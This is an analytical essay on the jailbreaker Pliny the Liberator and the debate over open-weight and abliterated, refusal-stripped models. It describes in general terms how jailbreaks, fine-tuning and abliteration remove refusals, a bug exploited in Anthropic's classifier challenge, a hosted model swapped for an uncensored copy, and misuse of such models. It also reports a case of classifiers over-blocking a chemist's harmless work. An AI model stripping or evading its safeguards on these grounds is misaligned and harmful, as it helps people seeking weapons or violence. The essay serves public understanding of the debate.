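# Pliny the Liberator on open-weight and uncensored AI models

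## Who Pliny is and what open-weight and uncensored models are

Pliny the Liberator is the pseudonym of someone who jailbreaks AI models, which means writing prompts that get a model to give answers its developer meant it to withhold. Pliny has worked in public since 2023, mostly on X, and has become a well-known opponent of the restrictions AI companies place on their products. These restrictions, or guardrails, include the training that teaches a model to refuse requests, the standing instructions a company gives it, and classifiers, which are separate programs that screen the model's inputs and outputs. Pliny argues that guardrails do little to stop people who mean harm. Pliny also favours open releases and publishes altered models that no longer refuse requests.

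### Pliny's public work

Jailbreaking already had a following when Pliny took it up. Fortune (2023) profiled one early enthusiast, Alex Albert, a 22-year-old computer science student who treated ChatGPT's refusals as puzzles. In TWiT's *Intelligent Machines 849 transcript* (2025), from a weekly technology podcast, Pliny describes having no technical background and coming to jailbreaking through an interest in prompting, around the time of GPT-4's launch in March 2023. Pliny does seem to have started that year, but the accounts conflict on the month. VentureBeat's *An interview with the most prolific jailbreaker of ChatGPT* (2024) says Pliny's community on the chat platform Discord was founded in May 2023, but in the same article, from May 2024, Pliny dates the first jailbreaking to "about 9 months ago", or roughly August. Pliny also recalls that the community's first members challenged one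 another to leak custom GPTs, which OpenAI didn't introduce until November 2023.

Pliny gained wider attention with GPT-4o. OpenAI presented the model at about 10:30 a.m. Pacific time on 13 May 2024, and at 2:29 p.m. Pliny, who then went by Pliny the Prompter, posted a prompt that got around its restrictions. Pliny became known for breaking models this quickly. When the TWiT hosts asked whether there was any model Pliny had failed to break, Pliny answered "Not yet" and said it had been "day one every time".

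How much that record shows depends on what counts as a break. Getting one forbidden answer out of a model is easier than getting all of them with one method. Anthropic set a public challenge closer to the second kind, and Pliny did not finish it. In another podcast interview, Latent Space's *Jailbreaking AGI* (2025), Pliny describes beating about four of the eight levels before a bug in the interface let an old answer pass on the rest. Anthropic fixed the bug and reset Pliny to the beginning. Pliny then refused to compete unless the company published the data it was collecting from participants, and did not take part in the cash bounty that followed.

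The Discord community is called BASI, after "Benevolent ASI" (artificial superintelligence). Pliny told VentureBeat that its purpose is to teach prompting and jailbreaking and to advance red teaming, the practice of attacking a system to find its weak points. John V, a collaborator who appeared alongside Pliny on Latent Space, put its size at about 40,000 people, while the TWiT host Leo Laporte counted more than 100,000 members, with about 50,000 of them present. Pliny, who founded the community, is sceptical of guardrails, but John V said that several AI security start-ups scrape the server to build their own.

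BT6 is smaller and more selective, with 28 hackers in two cohorts, according to Latent Space. John V described its ethos as radical transparency and radical open source, but the group will usually agree to keep quiet if a client offers early access to a new system in return: "we're open source up until we can't be." Pliny added that its contract work never involves making a model refuse more or changing its personality, which Pliny calls lobotomization. The group looks for holes through which an AI agent might, for example, leak somebody's credit card number, and it advises clients to repair the surrounding system before they retrain the model. Pliny therefore accepts protective measures but objects to putting them inside the model.

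Pliny publishes much of this work in two collections on the code-sharing site GitHub. Libertas contains jailbreak prompts. Claritas contains system prompts that Pliny has extracted from AI products, which are the standing instructions a company gives its model before a user types anything. On TWiT, Pliny compared publishing them to publishing an "ingredient list" for something a billion people now consume. In the same interview, Pliny expressed a preference for the job description "danger researcher", meaning someone who finds out as fast as possible what models can do, including harmful abilities, and leaves prevention to controls in the physical world. Pliny's example is the drug trade, where limits on buying pseudoephedrine can prevent harm that a chatbot's refusal cannot. The analogy fits harms that require a scarce material, but it applies less well to malware, which Pliny also mentions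 and which requires no such material.

### Open-weight, open-source and closed models

A language model is stored as a very large file of numbers, called weights, which training sets. Anyone who has the file and enough computing power can run the model. The developer of a closed model keeps the file private, so users send their text to servers run by the developer or a partner. With an open-weight model, the developer posts the file for anyone to download, run and alter.

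Strictly, "open source" means releasing the training code as well, and on stricter definitions the data, so that outsiders can study how the model was made or rebuild it. People often ignore this distinction in conversation. Pliny calls downloadable models "open source" on TWiT, and uses the same phrase for jailbreak techniques, system prompts and competition data. For questions of misuse, the weights are what matter, since a person can modify a model without ever seeing its training data.

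The developer of a closed model keeps control after release and can withdraw the model altogether. Claude Fable, an Anthropic model, was unavailable for a time in mid-2026, amid a dispute with the US administration that partly concerned jailbreaks, and the programmer Simon Willison doubted on his blog that users would be "getting Fable back any time soon". A developer cannot withdraw an open-weight model once other people have copies of the weights. It can publish a corrected version, but the old one still works. It does not see the prompts, so it cannot notice that someone is using them to plan a crime, and it has no account to close if it finds out another way. A licence may forbid certain uses, but enforcing it requires a court and an identifiable defendant. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*, an explainer from October 2026, raises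 both concerns at a time when China has embraced such models and, according to researchers, is closing the gap with the United States.

When someone downloads an open-weight model, they don't get the classifiers and system prompts that run on the developer's own service. Refusal training is the only one of these protections included in the download, because it is part of the weights. A copy on someone's own computer therefore starts with one layer of protection, while the developer's hosted version may have several.

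Many people use open-weight models through a hosting company instead of downloading them. The company can filter and monitor use, and ban customers. This restores some oversight, but only the host has it, and it ends when the customer leaves.

### Three ways past a refusal

People who write about uncensored AI often treat jailbreaking, fine-tuning and abliteration as the same thing. A harmless request helps to show the differences, such as someone asking how to pick the lock on their own shed after losing the key. Fortune reported that in April 2023 ChatGPT refused to explain how to pick a lock, saying that doing so "is illegal and can be used for unlawful purposes".

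A user who jailbreaks ChatGPT can get instructions it would normally refuse to give, but only in that conversation, and the model's weights don't change. Another user who asks for the same thing in plain words still gets a refusal. OpenAI can review the exchange, train the model against the prompt or suspend the account. How well such fixes hold is disputed. VentureBeat wrote that OpenAI had patched a GPT-4o jailbreak that let users have uploaded X-rays analyzed, which the model would not ordinarily do. In the same article, Pliny said that none of the jailbreaks had "ever been fully patched" and that a few retries or changed words brought them back.

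Or they could download an open-weight model and fine-tune it, which means training it further, in this case on examples of questions with helpful answers. This changes the weights, so everyone who uses that copy gets the lock-picking instructions without any special prompt. Which requests the model stops refusing depends on the examples. A careful hobbyist might aim for a model that explains lock-picking but still refuses to help with explosives, though the training can also affect its answers on other subjects. Fine-tuning can also teach a model new information, so a person with bad intentions may want it for more than removing refusals.

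Abliteration also changes the weights, but without training on new examples. Models tend to show a characteristic internal signal when they are about to refuse, and the edit suppresses that signal. The shed owner gets an answer, but so does anyone whose request the model was right to refuse, because the edit acts on refusal in general. The edit adds no knowledge, so a model that was bad at locksmithing will now answer questions about it but still be bad at it. Pliny's OBLITERATUS toolkit is an abliteration tool.

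Neither of these changes affects people who use the original model, unless somebody swaps the copies. That happened in November 2026 to customers of Prime Intellect, a company that hosts open models. Faisal (2026) reports in *Hackers Quietly Swapped a Hosted DeepSeek Model for 53 Hours* that an intruder replaced the company's DeepSeek V4.1 Flash model with a publicly available version that someone had altered to remove refusals. The altered model refused almost nothing on safety benchmarks. Its results on two capability tests, including the science exam GPQA Diamond, did not change, and the rest of the set-up was the same, so customers had little reason to suspect anything during the 53 hours the swap lasted. Two benchmarks cannot rule out damage elsewhere, but in this case removing the refusals caused no loss of capability that the company's tests could detect, which is more or less why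 abliteration attracts users and worries critics. Faisal uses "abliteration" for any modification that reduces refusals, though strictly the term covers only the kind of edit described above.

An uncensored model is an open-weight model that someone has altered after release, by fine-tuning or abliteration, so that it seldom or never refuses. The word "uncensored" assumes that the refusals were censorship. After hearing Pliny on the TWiT show, the Canadian education writer Stephen Downes asked in *elder-plinius* (2025) whether guardrails censor the people who use AI as well as the AI, and what part governments and schools should then have in designing them. The charge of censorship has some force in the shed owner's case and much less when the refused request is for help with a weapon, but abliteration doesn't distinguish between the two.

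### The view in May 2024

Pliny's early position concerned closed chatbots more than open models. In the VentureBeat interview, Pliny hoped jailbreaks would lead people to see guardrails and content filters as "relatively fruitless endeavors". Pliny said it would probably be better to remove the "chains", both for transparency and freedom of information and because doing so might make a future conflict between humans and sentient AI less likely.

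The GPT-4o jailbreak, four hours after the model's launch, supported the claim that guardrails are fruitless, but other parts of the interview count against it. Pliny said the hardest models to jailbreak were those that accept only limited kinds of input or whose filters wipe the whole conversation, so some guardrails evidently gave more trouble than others. Pliny also defended jailbreaking as the best chance of finding harmful vulnerabilities "and patching them before they get out of hand", which makes sense only if patches do some good.

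Transparency is the stronger argument, because outsiders who only get refusals learn little about what a model can do. But it more directly supports giving researchers access than removing guardrails for everyone. Pliny answered on TWiT a year and a half later that even well-known researchers have great difficulty getting versions without guardrails.

The point about future conflict assumes that AI systems will be sentient, that they will experience restrictions as something like chains, and that they will hold this against people. Pliny did not argue for any of these assumptions in the interview. On Latent Space, Pliny returned to the idea in a form that assumes less, saying that people and models will grow into a kind of symbiosis and that how free one is will affect the other.

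By December 2025 Pliny was still calling guardrails a "fruitless endeavor", but for a different reason. In 2024 he said that they failed. In the TWiT interview he said that they would matter little even if they worked, because an attacker stopped by a lab could switch to an open model.

### How far to trust the record

Most of what Pliny has said on these subjects is in short posts on X, some of which survive on the link-sharing site Digg. The posts are often jokey (Pliny's summary of the early years is "just prompting and shitposting"), and Pliny seldom gives reasons in them. The longer statements come from the 2024 interview, which VentureBeat conducted by direct message and printed verbatim, and from the two podcasts released in December 2025.

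The podcasts are more detailed but less dependable, because software made the transcripts. TWiT warns readers of this, and its transcript attributes to Pliny the host's question about whether Pliny is a black hat or a white hat. When asked whether companies try to stop the jailbreaking, Pliny replies in the transcript, "I haven't banned pretty quickly a few times." Pliny most likely said "I've been banned", which would be a change from 2024, when Pliny reported warnings but no bans. The Latent Space transcript numbers its speakers instead of naming them and at one point gives Pliny's name as "Tony the Liberator".

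Summaries tend to make the guests' views sound more absolute than they were. The Latent Space show notes give BT6's attitude as "if you can't open-source the data, we're not interested", which is stricter than John V's position on air, where he described an exception. They also list "security theater" among the guests' themes, though the transcript suggests that a host supplied the phrase. TWiT's *AI Cricket Sorting* (2025) includes a partly AI-written article claiming that malicious use "will always migrate" to open models. Pliny qualified his version of this claim, saying that things might be different if the labs were far enough ahead of open source.

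Pliny regularly announces jailbreaks of open-weight models on X, and the GitHub collection includes prompts for DeepSeek's models. These announcements are evidence about the models' refusals, but they don't show that Pliny supports releasing the weights. Pliny also announces jailbreaks of new closed models, usually on the day of release, while objecting to how their makers run them. Only posts that address the decision to publish the weights are evidence of Pliny's opinion of it.

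## Pliny's case for open releases and its limits

Pliny has seldom discussed whether to publish a model's weights. The reasons for favouring it come mostly from the two podcasts of December 2025, where Pliny was usually talking about prompts, data or guardrails. Pliny thinks that information should be free in most cases, that a few companies should not decide what is acceptable for a billion users, and that many outside researchers will find unknown dangers faster than a few laboratories can. These claims are independent, and not all of them imply that weights should be published.

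### Free information

When the TWiT co-host Jeff Jarvis asked why opening models up was important, Pliny answered that "information wants to be free and it probably should be in most cases". Jarvis, who has written a book about the age of print, compared guardrails to an episode in Italy in the 1470s, when a Latin translator took offence at an edition of the Roman writer Pliny the Elder and demanded that the Pope censor printing plates in advance. Jarvis said the press was a general machine and nobody could anticipate or control everything people would do with it. Pliny called this "a perfect analogy".

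The comparison works well for a chatbot that refuses to repeat what is in a library book, but less well for one that can write a program to order, because a printing press only copies what somebody has already worked out. Jarvis seems to have noticed this after Pliny left the show, remarking that for Pliny "functionality wants to be free" as well. The host, Leo Laporte, replied that computing is information too. That is true of the weights, which are a file, but a person who can't program gets much more from a model that writes malware than from a textbook on the subject. Freedom of information is a good argument for publishing system prompts, but only part of a good argument for publishing weights.

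### Who decides what is acceptable

Pliny also objects to AI companies acting as "arbiters" of morality and safety, which Pliny called a slippery slope. Pliny describes chatbots as "exocortexes", or outer brains, through which more than a billion people now run their decisions, so a rule that one company adopts for its own reasons affects the thinking of many people.

Pliny's example on TWiT was a chemistry professor who ran a nonprofit building AI agents for chemical research. The professor could no longer use Claude, Anthropic's model, because its classifier kept blocking harmless work, and Pliny had to jailbreak the model to get the information. Anthropic's figures suggest that this is rare. In its *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), adding an improved set of classifiers raised Claude's refusal rate by 0.38% in a sample of 5,000 conversations, which was not statistically significant.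 But that figure is an average across all Claude users, most of whom never ask about chemistry. A classifier that screens for chemical weapons could barely change the average and still make Claude useless to a chemist.

Open weights help here because a user who dislikes the developer's rules can change them. Techdirt (2026), a technology policy blog, argues that people who worry about the Chinese government's influence can run a copy of a Chinese model outside China and adjust it. Most people will use the model unchanged, so the developer still has a good deal of influence over them. Open weights let people escape that influence if they can alter the model or get a copy that someone else has altered.

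### Many researchers

Pliny's priority is finding dangers that nobody knows about yet. On Latent Space, Pliny said that "speed of exploration is the metric that matters to me" and that the companies do not have enough researchers to explore everything their models can do. Pliny therefore said on TWiT that the safest developers are those who contribute most to that exploration, including the "dark corners".

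The argument depends on two assumptions that Pliny did not defend at length. One is that outsiders will find dangers early enough for somebody to act on them, and the other is that those people will act faster than anyone trying to exploit the same finding. Anyone with an account can test a closed model by prompting it, but researchers who study how a model works inside need its weights or special permission from the developer. When the Latent Space hosts brought up this kind of work, called mechanistic interpretability, John V said it was the direction to take "instead of putting bubble wrap on everything". Pliny's argument about research supports open weights most directly in the case of interpretability.

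### The Anthropic challenge

Pliny applied the same reasoning to data in February 2025. Anthropic had put a version of Claude behind its new classifiers and invited the public to attack it from 3 to 10 February. Participants had to get detailed answers to eight questions about chemical weapons, ideally with a single method, known as a universal jailbreak. An interface bug let Pliny through the later levels, which VentureBeat also reported at the time. Pliny then asked what participants would get in return for starting again. Pliny said Anthropic was "farming" a dataset from the community for free and ought to publish it.

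On 5 February, Anthropic instead offered $10,000 to the first person to pass all eight levels and $20,000 to the first to do so with a universal jailbreak. Pliny did not take part and says the company never released the data.

The contest went ahead with 339 participants, who spent about 3,700 hours on more than 300,000 chats. The classifiers held for five days. In the last two days four participants cleared every level, one of them with a method that Anthropic accepted as universal, and the company paid out a total of $55,000. In an earlier private test, 183 people had spent more than 3,000 hours over two months without finding a universal jailbreak. The two results are not strictly comparable, because the earlier system was stricter and refused too many harmless requests, while the public contest had an automatic grader that gave participants immediate feedback on whether an answer was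 good enough. Still, the public contest is fair evidence for Pliny's view that a crowd will find holes that a company and its chosen testers have missed.

The crowd did this without the weights, however, so Anthropic could benefit from many outside testers while keeping the model closed. The contest could not reveal an unknown danger, because Anthropic had chosen the eight questions beforehand. A researcher with an open-weight model can ask anything without risking an account ban.

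Pliny argued that contributors deserve to see the data, "the fruits of their collective labors". Anthropic published the results and a general description of what had worked, but not the attempts themselves. It had an obvious reason for caution, since the successful attempts contained detailed answers about chemical weapons. Removing the answers would have solved only part of the problem, because the prompts would still have shown other people how to get them. Other organisers have accepted Pliny's condition that the data be made public. Pliny contributed a track to HackAPrompt, a prompt-hacking competition, on that understanding, and said on Latent Space that the data was released. Pliny's Discord community, BASI, sets the same condition for its partnerships.

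### Reactions to open-weight releases

Pliny's enthusiasm for open data is much better documented than any support for particular open-weight releases. Meta published the weights of Llama 3.1 405B, then among the largest open-weight models, in July 2024 and those of Llama 4 in April 2025, but Pliny is not on record supporting either decision.

There is also no statement on record from Pliny in support of DeepSeek, the Chinese company whose R1 model drew worldwide attention to open weights in January 2025. DeepSeek came up in the TWiT interview only when Laporte read from Pliny's jailbreak prompts for a later model, and Pliny called them "a fun example". Earlier in that interview, Jarvis called European talk of banning open models absurd, but Laporte invited another host to ask the next question and Pliny did not respond to the remark. In August 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss, its first open-weight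 language models since 2019. Pliny had spent two years criticising the company's restrictions, but no statement of support for this release is on record either.

The exception is Kimi K3, a Chinese model that Pliny called the "new frontier champion of open-weight AI" on 17 July 2026. This praises K3 as an open-weight model, but it is more about how good the model is than about why its developer was right to publish it. Pliny's conduct is probably stronger evidence of support for open releases, since the modified models Pliny publishes could not exist if nobody had released the originals.

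### The exceptions Pliny allows

Pliny accepts some limits on openness. On TWiT, Pliny allowed for "a few exceptions" to free information but did not name them. On Latent Space, Pliny accepted that publication of a dataset "can be on delay" and that it was fine to keep one from a "direct enemy", but complained that researchers fail to share even with friendly colleagues in their own country. Pliny also told TWiT about making "plenty of responsible disclosures", which are private reports that let a company fix a flaw before others learn of it.

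These limits suit prompts and datasets, which their owner can share selectively, but they are harder to apply to weights. A developer can delay a release or give defenders an early copy, but once the weights are public, a direct enemy can get them too. Anyone who took the exception for direct enemies seriously would have trouble publishing the weights of the most capable models at all. Pliny was talking about datasets and did not address this.

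In practice, Pliny has used a different exception, withholding a universal jailbreak on 24 July 2026 for fear of "more model bans".

### The suspension of Fable 5

The fear stemmed from an order the US government gave Anthropic on 12 June 2026, three days after the company launched Claude Fable 5. Anthropic had to cut off all foreign nationals from that model and from Mythos 5, another of its most capable models, including those who lived in the United States or worked for Anthropic. Stan (2026) explains in *US orders Anthropic to shut down Fable 5 and Mythos 5* that the company could not reliably tell foreign users from American ones in real time, so it switched both models off for everybody. This was apparently the first time the US government had forced a commercial AI product offline.

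Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the order gave no specific details, but that officials seemed to have learned of a way to jailbreak the model. Press reports attribute the finding to researchers at Amazon, and Pliny had no reported part in it. Anthropic described the technique as narrow, essentially asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. The flaws in the demonstration were minor and already known, and other public models could find them without a jailbreak.

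Anthropic had an incentive to play the matter down, but the security specialist Kate Moussouris, whom Willison quotes, gave a similar account. The researchers asked several Claude models to review code for security issues, using both open-source code with known vulnerabilities and new code with vulnerabilities they had planted. The supposed jailbreak amounted to "fix this code", an ordinary request from a programmer.

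The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and customers got Fable 5 back the next day, according to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic had added guardrails in the meantime and agreed to look for security risks, work with the government on protocols for future models and report malicious activity. DW reports that the Commerce Department could still reimpose the restrictions if circumstances changed or the company did not meet its commitments.

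This makes Pliny's caution easy to understand. If officials would shut down a model over a narrow technique for getting code fixed, they might do at least as much over a universal jailbreak, which Anthropic had said in its statement no tester had yet found for Fable 5. The model also came back from the June episode with more guardrails than before, which Pliny must have disliked. It is less certain that publication would have led to another ban, because the government had backed down within three weeks and Anthropic had warned that applying the same standard to every company would halt new releases across the industry.

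### Whether anyone can recall a release

Anthropic could obey the June order, but no such order could have removed Kimi K3 from the computers of people who had already downloaded it. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) describes opposing views of this fact. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argues that developers of open-weight models lose the ability to revoke access, update guardrails or prevent misuse. Supporters of open weights want developers to give up this control so that no single company can decide who uses a model. By Anthropic's count, hundreds of millions of people saw in the June order what depending on one company can mean.

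The disagreement intensified in late July. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) recounts that Kimi K3 had come close to the best American models, and officials were reportedly considering banning US companies from using Chinese open-weight models. The industry responded with an open letter, Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), dated 24 July, the day Pliny withheld the jailbreak. Techdirt credits Nvidia with organizing it, while Willison (2026) says in *Open letters about AI development* that Microsoft shepherded it. The letter started with 25 signatories and had 235 by 2 August. Google and OpenAI signed after a few days, but Anthropic did not.

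The signatories admit that released weights are "beyond the original developer's control" and that modified versions are difficult to trace or reverse. They consider the risk worth taking because they argue that attackers will use advanced AI, so defenders need models of similar ability, and that a large community of researchers can find weaknesses a single company would miss. This is close to Pliny's argument about many researchers, but the two differ sharply on safeguards. The signatories expect the community to develop them, whereas Pliny mostly regards safeguards inside a model as an obstacle to the research.

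Amodei replied for Anthropic on 27 July. He wrote that the company had never advocated a ban on open-weight models, and that those without dangerous capabilities were "a public good". He was concerned about highly capable ones, whose weights "cannot be withdrawn" once released. He argued that a ban on American businesses would not help, since legitimate American businesses are unlikely to be the ones misusing models. He proposed mandatory safety tests before release for every sufficiently capable model, open or closed, and admitted that the tests would have to be global, and include China, to be effective.

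Amodei also disputed that wide access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. In biology, for example, he said a capable model might help somebody quickly turn a virus into a weapon, while developing and distributing a defence takes years. He thought testing should determine whether this worry is justified.

Techdirt was not persuaded. It pointed out that people find and fix flaws sooner in open-source software, and that Amodei gave little evidence that AI would be different. It also saw a commercial motive in his call for a crackdown on industrial-scale distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Techdirt argued that a crackdown would hold back cheaper competitors without improving safety. Mandatory testing might do the same if only the largest companies could afford it.

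This is partly fair, since Anthropic sells access to closed models and loses business to rivals' open ones. But Amodei had presented the crackdown on distillation mainly as a way to keep authoritarian states from catching up, not to prevent misuse. The testing proposals he welcomed would also exempt less capable models built by start-ups and universities, though an expensive test could still burden a smaller company that builds a very capable model.

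The comparison with software is weaker than Techdirt suggests. Somebody who runs a web server wants to fix a security hole because it puts their own server at risk, but somebody using an open-weight model to plan an attack doesn't want a safer version and can keep using the old one. Many researchers may well find the danger sooner, which could help people prepare, for example by fixing vulnerable software, but this doesn't take the capability away from anyone who already has the file. The objection about recall is therefore strongest for harms like Amodei's biological example, where preparation is slow, and weaker where defenders can act on a discovery within days.

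According to The Next Web, Anthropic's Project Glasswing gives organisations that Anthropic has vetted early access to its cyber models so they can fix security holes. Anthropic gets outside help without publishing the weights, so it can still withdraw the models. But it also decides who counts as a researcher, and Pliny complains that independent researchers struggle to get access.

### Is withholding the jailbreak consistent?

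Pliny had allowed for exceptions, so holding back the jailbreak in July did not break an absolute rule. But the reason Pliny gave is not among the exceptions described on the podcasts. Pliny was worried about how governments would react, which is different from worrying that an enemy would use the jailbreak.

Withholding the prompt fits the general case for openness if the aim is to explore models as fast as possible, as Pliny said on Latent Space. A ban that takes a model away from everyone slows exploration far more than one missing prompt. But Pliny had told TWiT that publishing jailbreak techniques gives people the "freedom of information they deserve". If people deserve the information, fear of an official overreaction is a poor reason to keep it from them, since governments and companies that restrict information can usually point to bad consequences too.

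By withholding the jailbreak, Pliny also acted rather like Anthropic, which had privately decided that the public was better off without the challenge data. The scale is very different, since one jailbreaker's silence does not limit what a billion people can ask, and somebody else may find the same method. Pliny can still publish the jailbreak once the danger of bans has passed, which would make the refusal the kind of delay Pliny had already accepted. A published jailbreak could not have been withdrawn, and critics of open-weight releases urge caution about weights for the same reason.

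## Pliny's case for releasing uncensored models

Pliny held back one jailbreak in July 2026 but has freely published altered models, which also can't be recalled once released. The main release is OBLITERATUS, a free toolkit from 2026 that abliterates open-weight models. Pliny has also released several models already altered with OBLITERATUS, including versions of Google's Gemma 4 and Alibaba's Qwen3.8. People can download these and run them like any other model, without using the toolkit.

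### What the releases are for

*The Persuasion Architecture of OBLITERATUS*, a critical essay on austegard.com, quotes much of the documentation for the OBLITERATUS toolkit. An AI assistant built on Claude wrote the essay, and Oskar Austegard edited it. In the quoted passages, Pliny describes the toolkit as a way of "understanding and removing refusal behaviors" and argues that refusals get in the way of legitimate research, creative writing and red teaming. Pliny also appeals to user freedom, arguing that how models behave should be "decided by the people who deploy them" and not fixed in training. Pliny warns that an altered model is an object of study, "not a consumer product".

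The research case for uncensored models has a real basis. According to Stokel-Walker's *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (2026), Andrew Arditi and his colleagues found in 2024 that a small part of a model's internals could determine whether it refused a request. Abliteration is built on this finding. Researchers can use it to make refusals sturdier, but everyone else also learned from it how little they had to remove. Arditi told Stokel-Walker that he felt "a bit torn" about altered models.

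The essay on austegard.com accepts that the technical work is genuine and would be "straightforwardly valuable" if an alignment laboratory had published the same code with cleaned-up prompts and the aim of strengthening safety. It objects to how the work is packaged. The documentation calls refusals "chains" and doesn't discuss who might get hurt once they are removed. The toolkit's built-in harmful requests range from lock-picking to nerve agents. The toolkit also counts a reply as a refusal if the model answers but adds that the act is illegal. That is hard to justify on grounds of user freedom, since users still get the answer and can ignore the warning.

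### How much ability survives

OBLITERATUS's slogan ends with "Keep the brain", meaning that a model should lose its refusals and nothing else. In *Gemma 4 E4B*, the independent tester DreamFast compared the small Google model of that name with 23 altered versions, chosen because they were popular or recent. Most were abliterations, but a few were ordinary fine-tunes. DreamFast gave each model 13 ability tests and 400 harmful requests, and had another language model judge the 9,600 replies to the requests.

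The OBLITERATUS version's score on GSM8K, a set of arithmetic word problems, fell 20.9 points, from about 87% to 66%. It lost 14.4 points on a test of following instructions and 11.7 on a hard general-knowledge exam. It also failed to comply with 112 of the 400 harmful requests. Some of those failures may come from damage to the model rather than refusal, because 24 of its replies were blank and another 39 ran on until they hit the length limit.

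Other people's versions show that abliteration doesn't have to do this. Most of the altered models scored slightly higher than the original on GSM8K, usually by margins small enough to be due to chance. The one DreamFast rated best overall complied with 382 of the harmful requests, gained 1.3 points on GSM8K and lost 2.6 points on instruction following.

Even the careful edits seem to do some harm, though. All 23 versions did worse than the original on a multiple-choice form of TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model prefers true answers to popular misconceptions. The OBLITERATUS version dropped the most, by 11.5 points. The blog post *what does abliteration actually cost* reports a similar pattern in another maker's version of Qwen3.5 27B, which lost only 0.66 points on a broad knowledge test but 5.75 and 6.87 on two forms of TruthfulQA. Its author wonders whether abliteration makes models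 more agreeable, and so more likely to give the popular answer, but didn't test this.

The OBLITERATUS version was nevertheless the most popular of the 23, with 796,331 downloads, while the next had 55,337. DreamFast attributes this to Pliny's reach and to the story that an AI agent built the model on its own. The number of users must be smaller, since one person or automated system can download a file many times, but the audience is still strange for something that is not a consumer product. A researcher would probably do better with one of the lighter edits, because in a badly damaged model it is hard to tell which changes come from losing the refusals and which come from the damage.

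The project has reported much smaller losses for a larger model, Qwen3.8 27B, but these are its own measurements. An early edition of the model card, *Qwen3.8-27B OBLITERATED*, reported that the second version gained 1.1 points on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, based on 570 questions. A later edition uses a 5,700-question score for the original model and reports a loss of 0.3 points instead. It also lists a loss of 6.0 points for the first version, although the scores printed beside that figure differ by only 3.1.

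These figures can't show that the method has improved since Gemma, because the model is different and MMLU doesn't test arithmetic word problems or instruction following, where the Gemma version lost the most. But the project was willing to accept a lower score to get rid of "safety-lecture deflections". Its third Qwen version, which was changed for that purpose, scored two points lower than the second.

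### Controls in the physical world

The best defence of releasing an uncensored model is the argument Pliny made on TWiT about guardrails in general, that prevention belongs in the physical world. Pliny's example was methamphetamine, whose recipe is also Pliny's favourite test of whether a jailbreak has worked. The example suits the argument well, because a limit on pseudoephedrine purchases hinders a cook whether the recipe came from an uncensored model, a textbook or a friend. But physical controls and model guardrails aren't completely separate, since a capable model could help the cook find a substitute ingredient or a way round the purchase limit.

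Restricting supplies is less effective against pathogens. Companies that sell synthetic DNA can screen their orders, and laboratories can lock up dangerous strains. But much of the equipment has ordinary uses, and a pathogen reproduces, so somebody with a small sample doesn't have to keep buying more. The other main obstacle is laboratory skill, which a good enough model might partly replace. Pliny observed that nobody was known to have used AI to make a bioweapon. That was some reassurance about the models of 2025, but it is weak evidence that better ones would be safe.

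Malware is the hardest case for Pliny because making it requires no physical materials whose sale could be restricted. Cybercrime still depends on brokers who sell access to hacked networks, ways to move money, and markets for hacking tools, as Saxe explains in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*. Police and banks can act against these, and software companies can fix the flaws that malware exploits. But Saxe also expects privately run models to help criminals with many tasks at once, for instance by letting one person manage teams of hacking agents.

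Defenders also have less time than they did. The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that recent open-weight models match the hacking ability of closed models released four to seven months earlier, compared with six to ten months through most of 2025. In August 2026 the Chinese company Z.ai judged its GLM-5.3 so good at finding and exploiting security flaws that it delayed releasing the weights for two weeks, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Z.ai first gave selected security partners access to the model in controlled environments. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* records that the company then published the weights under a permissive licence.

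In September, Anthropic found that GLM-5.3 could write working exploits for known browser flaws in 12% of attempts. Stokel-Walker adds that in separate tests, the model complied with every harmful request once the researchers had removed its safety restrictions. Two weeks is enough time to fix some flaws, but many people take far longer to update their software.

Some harms involve no supplies or software flaws, so limiting purchases would not help. Samuel Hunter, a counterterrorism researcher, told NPR in *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* that he worried about some abliterated models cheerfully encouraging people who are planning violence, especially people with no other social contact. Pliny raised a similar concern about ordinary chatbots on TWiT, saying that encouraging suicide puts them in "different territory". He suggested more testing and education, which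 may help.

### What an uncensored version adds

Both sides argue about marginal risk because a dangerous release may add little to the danger that already exists. The obvious comparison for an uncensored model is the original weights, since anyone who can run one can run the other. Pliny saves users the work of removing the safeguards. Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity expert at the University of Surrey, accepted in Stokel-Walker's article that determined criminals could do this themselves, but he saw a difference between that and distributing altered models on a mass scale.

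NPR counted more than 6,000 abliterated models on the hosting site Hugging Face in May 2026, up from about 600 in 2024. Noam Schwartz, who runs an AI security company, said that removing guardrails once took a senior data scientist and that anyone with a $400 laptop could now do it. One more altered model matters little when there are thousands. But abliteration became easy because people published tools that automate it, and Pliny's OBLITERATUS is one of those tools, so Pliny can't treat that ease as unrelated to Pliny's own work.

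Because these models run on private computers, there is little evidence of what people do with them, and not enough to weigh the harm against the benefit. NPR found a member of a pro-ISIS chat room who claimed to have used an "uncensored" AI to research explosives for an attack on Trump Tower. On a cybercrime forum, it found a user recommending an abliteration tool to another who wanted to make scam calls. It also reported legitimate uses, such as cybersecurity research and police simulations of terrorist attacks. Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who develops a tool similar to Pliny's, compares AI models to search engines and says that some people will use any tool for crime.

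OpenAI tried to measure the potential harm of gpt-oss before releasing it in August 2025. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) imagined an attacker with technical expertise and millions of dollars to spend on computing. They trained the model to comply with unsafe requests, which brought refusals close to 0% while preserving its general ability. Then they trained it further on hacking challenges and on biology, where it could use a web browser.

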